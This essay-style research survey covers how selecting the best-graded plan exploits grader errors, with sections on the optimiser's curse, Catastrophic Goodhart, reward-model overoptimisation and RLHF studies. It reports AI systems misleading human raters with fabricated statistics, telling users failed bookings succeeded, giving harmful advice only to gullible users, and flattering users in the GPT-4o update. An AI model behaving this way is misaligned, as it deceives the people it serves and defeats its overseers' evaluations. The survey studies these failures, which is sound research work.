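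*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a system's incentive to exploit its helper from its ability to do so. Here, a planner that maximises the grade has the incentive by design, but its ability depends on how well it understands the evaluators and how much computing power it has. We can't infer either from the figure of 10^100.

The argument depends mostly on whether the planner can more easily design something that fools the evaluators or find a really good way of making diamonds. For a modest planner, building another diamond press may be much easier than disabling a large group of experts. The reverse could be true for a planner that understands people better than they understand themselves. Proponents are very confident that a capable planner would get past any grader people could train, even one somewhat smarter than itself. They may be right, but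 they don't derive this from the number of plans.

Some critics have suggested that a sensible planner would choose partly at random, with better odds for plans that score higher, because its estimates of the distant future are so uncertain. This makes little difference once the planner finds a plan with an absurdly high score. Under the formula that turns reward totals into predicted preferences, a ten-point lead gives a plan a more than 99.99% chance of being chosen over a single rival.

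### What the extra time buys

Evaluators with 5,000 years to think would catch many ordinary mistakes. They could repeat the calculations, picture the site and argue over every assumption, and someone would eventually ask about the weather during the pumping test. If haste were the only problem with human judgement, that much time would nearly solve it.

All of this depends on the evaluators staying sane and honest while they study the plan. If the plan impairs them in the first week, they may spend the rest of the 5,000 years elaborating on a delusion, or they may write down the score without finishing the evaluation.

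More time also means more exposure to anything in the plan that could impair the group's judgement. Suppose the chance of permanent impairment is one in 10,000 for each year of study. Over 5,000 years, the total chance is about 39%. If the yearly chance is one in 1,000, the total is more than 99%. These rates are invented, and a real group might notice a member behaving oddly and send him away. But he might convince his colleagues first, which is the kind of spreading corruption that Christiano worried about.

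The evaluators could reduce their exposure by studying the plan for a month and spending the rest of the 5,000 years on other things.

### Preparing first, and refusing to grade

One critic said that in the evaluators' place he would spend 4,999 years slowly and carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code without reading it.

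Proponents answered that unless his procedure graded every possible plan soundly, the planner would find one that fooled it. For the idealised maximiser this follows almost by definition, as long as the plan that fools the procedure also outscores the honest ones. The claim is too strong for a planner with limited knowledge and computing power, because the grader may only need to withstand the plans that the planner can find.

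The proposal does change two things. First, the evaluators do most of their thinking before the plan can influence them, so a plan that would have confused an unprepared reader may fail against people who have studied manipulation for thousands of years. Second, evaluators who are in doubt can refuse a plan instead of guessing at a score. They will sometimes reject a good plan this way, but when the planner has great power, that is usually much less harmful than giving a bad plan a high score.

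The critic's 4,999 years of preparation carry their own risk. That is longer than the time since the Egyptians built their first pyramids. People who spent that long changing their own minds might become very wise, or they might slowly come to care about things their earlier selves would have found bizarre. The planner would not have caused this change, but it could exploit it, because the same altered evaluators would judge every plan.

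The evaluators can also refuse to open a plan. But if they know nothing about a plan before they open it, they have to treat all plans alike and open either all of them or none. Opening none is safe but yields no diamonds. If they open all of them, they depend entirely on their preparation and on their ability to notice trouble while reading.

The evaluators need some information about a plan to decide how to treat it before opening it, perhaps its length, a helper's summary or the result of an automatic scan. A planner can then look for a short plan that gets a reassuring summary and passes the scan. An alarm based on this information is itself a judgement about the plan, so it can be wrong too.

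Designers also have to decide how a refusal affects the search. If a single refusal stopped the search, a planner that considered every plan would never choose one, because some plans are bound to look alarming. So a refusal has to either give that plan a very low score or remove it from the list. The planner then chooses the best of the plans that did not trigger a refusal.

Suppose 10^50 harmful plans would get an enormous score, and the alarm catches all but one in a million. That leaves 10^44 harmful plans, and the idealised maximiser needs only one. The same alarm would be excellent for a company that receives a few hundred proposals a year. It might also help a great deal against a real planner, because the remaining plans could be much harder to find.

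Feeling unsure is also an unreliable warning of persuasion. Someone who has fallen for a clever fraud often feels certain, and may resent being told that something is wrong. A plan that causes the evaluators to write down a huge number might remove their doubts by the same means.

Some alarms are more reliable than others, however. A program could accept only plans made up of entries from a fixed list of 50 factory operations. Like the multiplication check, it could be correct for every possible input, and no plan could get it to accept an operation outside the list. It would rule out plans that write new software or send messages to the public. People would still have to judge whether the permitted operations could combine into something harmful, but the range of possible consequences would be much narrower. The drawback is that the planner could no longer propose anything its designers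 left off the list.

### Grant-makers and their applicants

Another objection is that people already cope with proposals designed to impress them. Charitable foundations receive applications from many people, some of whom exaggerate or lie. Grant-making amounts to choosing the best-looking proposal, yet nobody concludes that it is doomed. Foundations know that some applicants are trying to mislead them, so they make their procedures harder to fool.

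Proponents replied that it makes sense for foundations to prepare for applicants who want money and status, because such people already exist and foundations can't change that. But the designers of an AI system decide what the planner wants. If someone could create the applicants from scratch, it would be foolish to create ones who cared only about the foundation's verdict and then spend money guarding against them. Part of the system would look for holes in the evaluation while another part tried to close them. Proponents added that such applicants might eventually understand the foundation's procedure well enough to write it out step by step.

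That is a good reason to prefer a planner with a different aim, if anyone knows how to build one, but it does not show that a better procedure would fail. Designers who can't be sure what aim their planner has learned are in much the same position as the foundation, because they may have accidentally trained it to seek high grades, as the applicant does.

The foundation has several advantages over the 5,000-year evaluators, though. It might receive 500 applications, nearly all from people roughly as able as its own staff. It can telephone a former employer, or pay a tenth of the money first and see what happens before paying the rest. An applicant who cheats may face a court, and the foundation can lose no more than the grant. The evaluators have only the plan and their own reasoning about it, and the planner carries out the winning plan in full.

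A planner's overseers could have several of these advantages. They could approve one stage of a plan at a time and compare the results with what the planner predicted. This would expose a plan that failed to produce the promised diamonds, provided that the overseers could count diamonds reliably and the early stages did no lasting damage. The analogy is therefore most useful as advice about how to set up the grading. It is much less reassuring when the planner is far more capable than its overseers and needs only one irreversible step.

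### Planning is hard to give up

The most practical objection is that even if much of the argument is right, it leaves open what developers should do. If the lesson is that nobody should build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans, that might be acceptable if planning turns out not to be very useful, or if developers agree to leave it out because it is dangerous. Even then, a system trained without explicit search might learn to plan internally and have the same problem. If planning is very useful and developers don't agree to leave it out, researchers still have to find out how to get its benefits safely.

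Competition makes this more pressing, because a developer who gives up a powerful method may lose to one who keeps it, in a market or in a war.

Proponents accept planning in general, but they object to a planner that pursues a high evaluation for its own sake, and to the idea that it should consider every possible plan. Someone going to the shops may compare two or three routes and take the one that seems best. She evaluates the routes because she wants to get to the shops, and she has no interest in finding one that would trick her into feeling wonderful about it. Proponents also doubt that an exhaustive maximiser would outcompete other planners, since it would spend effort looking for plans that defeat its own evaluation and more effort defending itself against them.

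Critics are only partly convinced, because even the shopper picks the best of the plans she considers, and some of those may appeal to her for bad reasons. Three routes to the shops are unlikely to include a dangerous one. But an AI system meant to match the achievements of a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as that society does, and societies quite often become convinced of disastrous ones. Proponents reply that such a system would at least try to avoid these mistakes, as most sensible people do, whereas a planner that aimed only for a high grade would search for them. How much this difference would reduce the danger depends on how common the misleading ideas are and how much searching the work requires, and nobody has measured either.

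## How choosing the best-graded plan selects for the grader's errors

The harm from picking the best-graded plan depends on how many plans the planner compares and how the grader's errors are distributed. When the errors are small and random, the winning plan is worse than its grade suggests but usually still good. A few enormous errors can make it no better than a plan picked at random.

### The optimiser's curse

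Suppose n plans have the same true value. Each plan's grade is its true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Any single grade is as likely to be too low as too high. But the planner picks the plan with the highest grade, which here is the one with the largest error, so the chosen plan's grade is too high on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options, the winner's grade is on average about 0.85 standard deviations of the grading error too high. With 30 options, it is about 2 standard deviations too high, according to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

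For any n, the largest error M averages at most s√(2 ln n). To show this, let t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all n errors X, because it is one of the terms. For a normal error, e^(tX) averages e^(t²s²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most n times that. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tM is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that M averages at most (ln n)/t + ts²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n).

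| Plans compared | Winner's expected error | Upper limit, s√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 2.1s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 3.7s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 5.3s |

Because the error grows very slowly with the number of plans searched, it is easier to reduce ordinary noise by adding graders than to offset that reduction by searching more plans. Averaging the scores of four independent graders halves s. If we use the upper limit as an approximation, a planner must search n⁴ plans instead of n to cancel that improvement, because the logarithm becomes four times as large and its square root doubles. A planner that used to search 1,000 plans would need to search a trillion. The approximation overestimates the error at these sizes, and about ten billion plans would actually be enough, but that is still ten million times as much searching to offset four times as much grading.

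The planner also loses nothing in this example, since all the plans are equally good. When true values differ, the best plan is more likely than the others to get the top grade. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and corrected their results after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. In the corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when the spacing is one standard deviation, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07 standard deviations and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

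If the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation v, then on average a share v²/(v² + s²) of a plan's lead over the average grade is real and the rest is error. If v and s are equal, the best-graded of 1,000 plans leads by about 4.6s, of which 2.3s is real. The best of a million leads by about 6.9s, of which 3.4s is real. Searching more plans therefore increases the amount by which the grade overstates the chosen plan's value, but the chosen plan is also better on average.

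### Rare, large errors

Now suppose a grader is accurate except that it wrongly gives a top grade to one plan in a billion. A blind search over a million plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan. Over ten billion plans, the chance is more than 99.99%. Testing the grader beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because a test on 100,000 random plans has only a 0.01% chance of including such a plan.

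A planner with a model of the grader can use it to narrow the search. If the model leads it to a region where one plan in a thousand fools the grader, it will need about a thousand attempts instead of a billion. Such a model doesn't help when the grader's errors are independent noise. The argument about the 5,000-year evaluators works only if their errors are rare, large and predictable to a planner.

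### Why the tail decides

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selection still improves true value. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. They write the grade U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. The error has a *heavy tail* if the chance that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(tx) times this chance grows without limit for every positive t. Normally distributed errors have a light tail.

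Their results concern a planner that accepts only plans graded above some threshold. If true value and error are independent, the error's tail is light enough, and true value has no upper bound, then the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average eventually falls back to the average over all plans, because a very high sum of value and error then nearly always comes from an extreme error.

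Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the acceptance threshold is 10. If the grader's error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, accepted plans have an average true value of about 5, but only about one plan in a trillion is accepted. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, about one plan in a thousand is accepted, and the average true value of accepted plans is about 0.3. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that average to about 0.03.

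The result matters for RLHF because RLHF uses a penalty to keep the trained model close to a reference model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model produce x. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the reward has a heavy tail, some models get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With the 1/x³ tail, a model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce outputs that score above 10,000. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If it instead produced outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times, its average reward would rise by at least as much, at a KL divergence of about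 0.0003 nats.

Limiting the size of the errors removes this loophole. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if all errors lie within a range of width w, a model at KL divergence K can increase the average overestimate by at most w√(K/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of w. A developer can bound a reward by clipping it, but clipping may discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

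Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in existing reward models. They had a version of Llama generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. These results suggest a light tail, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of the 10^2000 or more possible sequences, and a stronger method might find higher-scoring ones.

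Even light-tailed errors can keep a high threshold from selecting the best plans if the size of the error depends on the plan's value. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, a grader scores very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large normal errors on plans within one standard deviation of the average. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted plans come from this middling group. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value then tends to 0, but working through the normal densities gives 1, because the better plans in the group need a smaller error to pass. On either figure, the planner keeps choosing middling plans even though much better ones exist and the grader would score them correctly.

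### Correcting the grades

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before seeing the grades, the decision-maker writes down a prior, which is a distribution of how good plans usually are, and estimates how noisy each grade is. If plans' true values have mean m and standard deviation v, the decision-maker adjusts a grade g whose error has standard deviation s to m + (g − m) × v²/(v² + s²). This moves noisier grades further towards the average.

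Suppose the average plan is worth 5 and v is 2. A grade of 8 with an error size of 1 is corrected to 7.4, and a grade of 10 with an error size of 4 is corrected to 6, so the correction reverses the order of the two plans. If every grade is equally noisy, the order stays the same, so the decision-maker has a more realistic expectation but makes the same choice.

The remedy requires someone to know v and s. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the prior from the whole set of grades. Both of the early papers discussed in the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) use this method. It works best for what the plans have in common and gives little information about a rare kind of plan.

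A wrong prior can do a lot of harm when the planner searches widely. Suppose the designers assume that v and s are both 1 for each of a million plans, but one plan in 10,000 confuses the grader so much that its error size is 10. The best-graded of these roughly 100 plans will lead the average by about 25 points. The correction halves that lead to 12.6, which is still far above the best ordinary plan's corrected lead of 3.4, even though the winner's real lead averages only 0.25.

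Estimating the noise separately for each plan would fix this case if the estimates were accurate for the confusing plans. But the estimates would then be part of the grading procedure, so the search would favour plans whose noise was underestimated.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how selection affects true quality when the grader is a neural network. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

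They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted the gold reward R with two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
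- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In each case, the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they tested it at n = 60,000.

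Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold reward did not peak noticeably earlier when a 6-billion-parameter language model replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Both models were fairly small and had no information about the proxy beyond its scores, so a more capable planner might still exploit the proxy sooner. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

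Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived the same share given above, v²/(v² + s²), and noted that it implies gold reward should rise steadily. Kwa and colleagues think gold reward falls because the proxy's errors depend on quality, so the outputs it overrates most tend to have bad features. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails, unlike the open ones they tested. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. They also leave out human judges' errors, because they treat the gold model as always correct.

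### What later work has added

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exploit, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

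Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

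Each part of the minimum is a separate limit. A model that stays within K nats of a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards can improve on it only by a limited amount. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they cannot support a better choice than the best of 2M random draws, and the formula for the optimiser's curse already limits how good that choice can be. Once K is well above ln(pM), the data contain no further information about true reward, and extra optimisation risks following the proxy's mistakes. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

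Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This is good evidence about how much a proxy can learn from preference data. But the gold standard was again a model, and the theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so the result is weak evidence about rare plans that would fool people.

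True reward can also fall from the start, without rising first. Wahi illustrates this with a model that can give only five answers. The worst answer is worth nothing, and the model gives it half the time. If the proxy mainly overrates the two rarest answers, the average true reward under best-of-n sampling rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. If the proxy instead gives its highest score to the common, worthless answer, true reward falls immediately. A small search or a tight KL limit gives little protection against a grader error that the model already triggers often.

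### Is hacking an equilibrium?

In Wang and Huang's model, discussed earlier with the ten-year company plan, the agent neglects qualities that the grade leaves out, even though the model has no noise or lucky draws. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", because an agent with a fixed amount of effort cannot do better for itself under this grade by dividing that effort differently.

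Wang and Huang's main result, that neglecting the dimensions of quality that aren't evaluated makes the work worse, rests on four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure, and Wang and Huang apply this to AI systems.

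The proof assumes that some qualities have no weight at all in the grade, which the axioms do not guarantee. An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality and still depend on every quality. If the score is the true objective itself, for example, the evaluation has one dimension and quality has many, so the second axiom holds. But the agent's objective is then identical to the true objective, and nothing is distorted.

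Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything. They reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the others free. This is true, but if that direction is the right one, movement in the others doesn't change the value of the work. Wahi likewise points out that a single score can rank outputs perfectly. Whether it does depends on whether it values each quality correctly, not on how many dimensions it has. Real scores do get values wrong, so Wang and Huang's conclusion may often hold, but that is an empirical finding about graders.

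A second result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows more severe without bound as coverage falls towards zero.

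The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the growth in severity does not. The company-plan example can be extended to many equally valuable qualities, with λ, the grade's influence on the agent, kept at 0.9. If the grade counts each covered quality at its true worth, the loss is 23%, as before, when the grade covers half the qualities, and 42% when it covers a tenth. The loss is 23% again when the grade covers one in 100, and about 4% when it covers one in 1,000. The agent still puts too much effort into the graded qualities, but there are too few of them to take much from the rest.

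The result changes if the grade covers fewer qualities but keeps the same total weight, so that each quality it covers counts for more. The loss is then 65% when the grade covers a tenth of the qualities and 89% when it covers one in 100, and it approaches 100% as coverage falls to zero. A coding agent graded only on whether its program passes the tests may be close to this second case. Whether more tools make hacking worse therefore depends on how developers weight the qualities they can still check, which the axioms don't specify.

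## What happened when models were trained on human approval

Gao and colleagues treated a model's scores as the truth, so their curves don't show whether a language model that learns to exploit a reward model also learns to fool people. Testing this requires a task with a known right answer, a model trained on approval, and human raters who judge the model's answers without seeing the correct ones.

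### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (Jiaxin Wen, who led it, is not the Wen who worked on the experiments on criticising criticisms.) In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages, from the QuALITY dataset, averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

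Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to questions. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

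As usual in RLHF, training used a cheaper stand-in for the raters. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, a pilot study had found that raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

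| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

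Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the question raters made more mistakes when evaluating the trained models, even though they put in as much effort as before. The question raters used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models with true correctness as the reward, accuracy went up and the rate of accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning as such.

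The raters' comments suggest what the models had learned. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently, and in one case it made up statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained models wrote programs with fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on tests. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

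### A replication with the missing text restored

Wen and colleagues called the effect "unintended" sophistry because they believed their training procedure was ordinary and did nothing to encourage deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, which the original paper's list of training data confirms, and the model being trained received only about the first tenth of it. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these fragments contained enough to settle the question, it answered no in 86% to 89% of cases. A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't check whether its answers are correct, so about the only way to raise the score is to argue more convincingly.

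They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the model and its grader, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%.

In a further run with the passages cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't improve, but perhaps not why it got slightly worse. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. This narrow definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

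The replication had no human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes are more persuasive than before training. In the original experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted rose from roughly 22% to 35%. If the corrected model's mistakes are as persuasive as the original model's, that share would be about 20%, because only 28% of its answers are wrong. People would then accept slightly fewer wrong answers than before training, even though they would be worse at spotting errors.

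Wen's team replied that they had deliberately left out the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that smaller developers often cut long inputs too. This does describe some human feedback, but the raters in their own study had three minutes with the passage, so the reward model was given less information than the people it stood in for.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a whole field of research needs firmer evidence before it can support critical safety decisions.

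### Training on the users themselves

Micah Carroll, one of the three replicators, had already co-led a study that found manipulation, so he had little reason to want to dismiss the idea. In that study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the chatbot's users rated it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Language models played all the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly updated it on these ratings.

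Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. In another setting, the tool it used to book a ticket failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then ran therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of the users were gullible and the rest were independent-minded. The chatbot learned to recognise the gullible users from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

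A small minority can have this effect because the chatbot can tell users apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a gullible user and loses one with anybody else. If the chatbot gave it to everyone, it would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average, and training would discourage it. If the chatbot gives it only to the gullible 2%, it gains a point each time, and the other users' ratings do nothing to discourage it.

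When 2% of users were gullible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the harmful behaviour, as the trained model scored no worse than the original. In the booking task, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot started to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

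The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many real people are gullible, and they wrote the prompts that made the simulated users gullible. The study therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a minority if it exists. The researchers admit that some of their settings are unrealistic, and the conversations in their main experiments lasted only one or two turns.

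Williams and colleagues point out that paid labellers have an advantage over users. The model normally knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only mistakes that labellers in general make. An amplified human would lose some of this protection. HCH consists of copies of one person, Hugh, and a planner trained for long enough on his verdicts could learn weaknesses that only he has.

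Christiano had suggested that an overseer should inspect the agent's internal steps and reject any that aim to mislead the overseer. One of the therapy models offers a small test of this idea, because the researchers let it reason in a hidden scratchpad. It quite often wrote about manipulating the user, though nearly always with the claim that this was for the user's own good. An overseer who read the scratchpad would have caught some of the manipulation, unless they accepted that excuse. But the scratchpad wasn't used in training, so the model had never been rewarded for writing reasoning that looked harmless. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

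### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably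 amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the causes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the ratings. The episode does show that a reward based partly on approval can go wrong in a product with a very large number of users, even without the cut-off passages or scripted users of the laboratory studies.

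OpenAI also relied on approval when it decided to launch. A small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. The automated evaluations generally looked good too, though none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent a good deal of time with the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The users' trial was a poor check on the training because a preference for agreeable replies would raise both the reward and the trial results. The testers' doubts were vaguer but came from a different kind of judgement.

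### Helping people judge, and trusting the help too much

Both problems might shrink if raters had help. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this with existing models, called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. The participants are not allowed to consult the experts, whose answers serve as the answer key. For the help to count as useful, participant and model together must outperform either alone, and ideally come close to the experts.

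In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which people just talked to a language model before answering questions about QuALITY passages or from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. According to the summary in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the human-model teams did better than either people or models alone.

How much a person and a model gain from working as a team depends on what the person does when the model is wrong. If a question has two possible answers, the team is right with probability at + (1 − a)(1 − f), where a is the probability that the model is right, t is the probability that the person accepts a right answer, and f is the probability that they accept a wrong one. If the person accepts everything, t = f = 1 and the team is right as often as the model.

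Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 90% of its right answers. If the person also accepts 47% of its wrong answers, as Wen's raters did before the Chatbot Arena training, the team is right 79% of the time. If the person accepts 70% of the wrong answers, as the raters did after the training, the team is right 72% of the time, so the person adds almost nothing. If the person accepts 80% of them, the team does worse than the model alone. Bowman's participants talked to a model that had not been trained on their verdicts, so his result corresponds to the situation before training.

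Wen and colleagues hired 45 question raters and gave each ten practice arguments to judge. They dropped ten raters with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They also dropped half of the 20 programming recruits for carelessness or cheating, such as submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. The published error rates therefore come from the more careful recruits, and a less selected group might well have done worse.

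A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues note that most oversight experiments check only whether the judge was right to reject an answer, not whether the judge found the actual mistake. Ana might reject the water plan because a helper wrongly tells her that the pipes are too narrow, when the real flaw is that the pumping test was done in a wet year. She would be right to reject the plan, but she would then approve one with wider pipes that relied on the same test. To let researchers measure this kind of failure, they had experts mark the specific errors in flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Part of their collection consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but give a faulty account of its errors.

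### Persuasion in conversation

The models in these training experiments were small, and the raters mostly read a single argument. Current systems can hold a conversation and adapt to the listener. Even if these systems changed people's minds in conversation, that would be weak evidence that they could mislead a careful grader.

People can be persuaded without being fooled. A decision to donate to charity has no correct answer to check it against, and someone who gives after hearing a good argument hasn't made a mistake. Wen's false positives are better evidence of people being fooled, because the raters accepted answers that the researchers knew were wrong. Ana also has defences that a person asked for a donation usually lacks. She can put the plan aside, check its figures against other documents and ask a colleague who hasn't read it.

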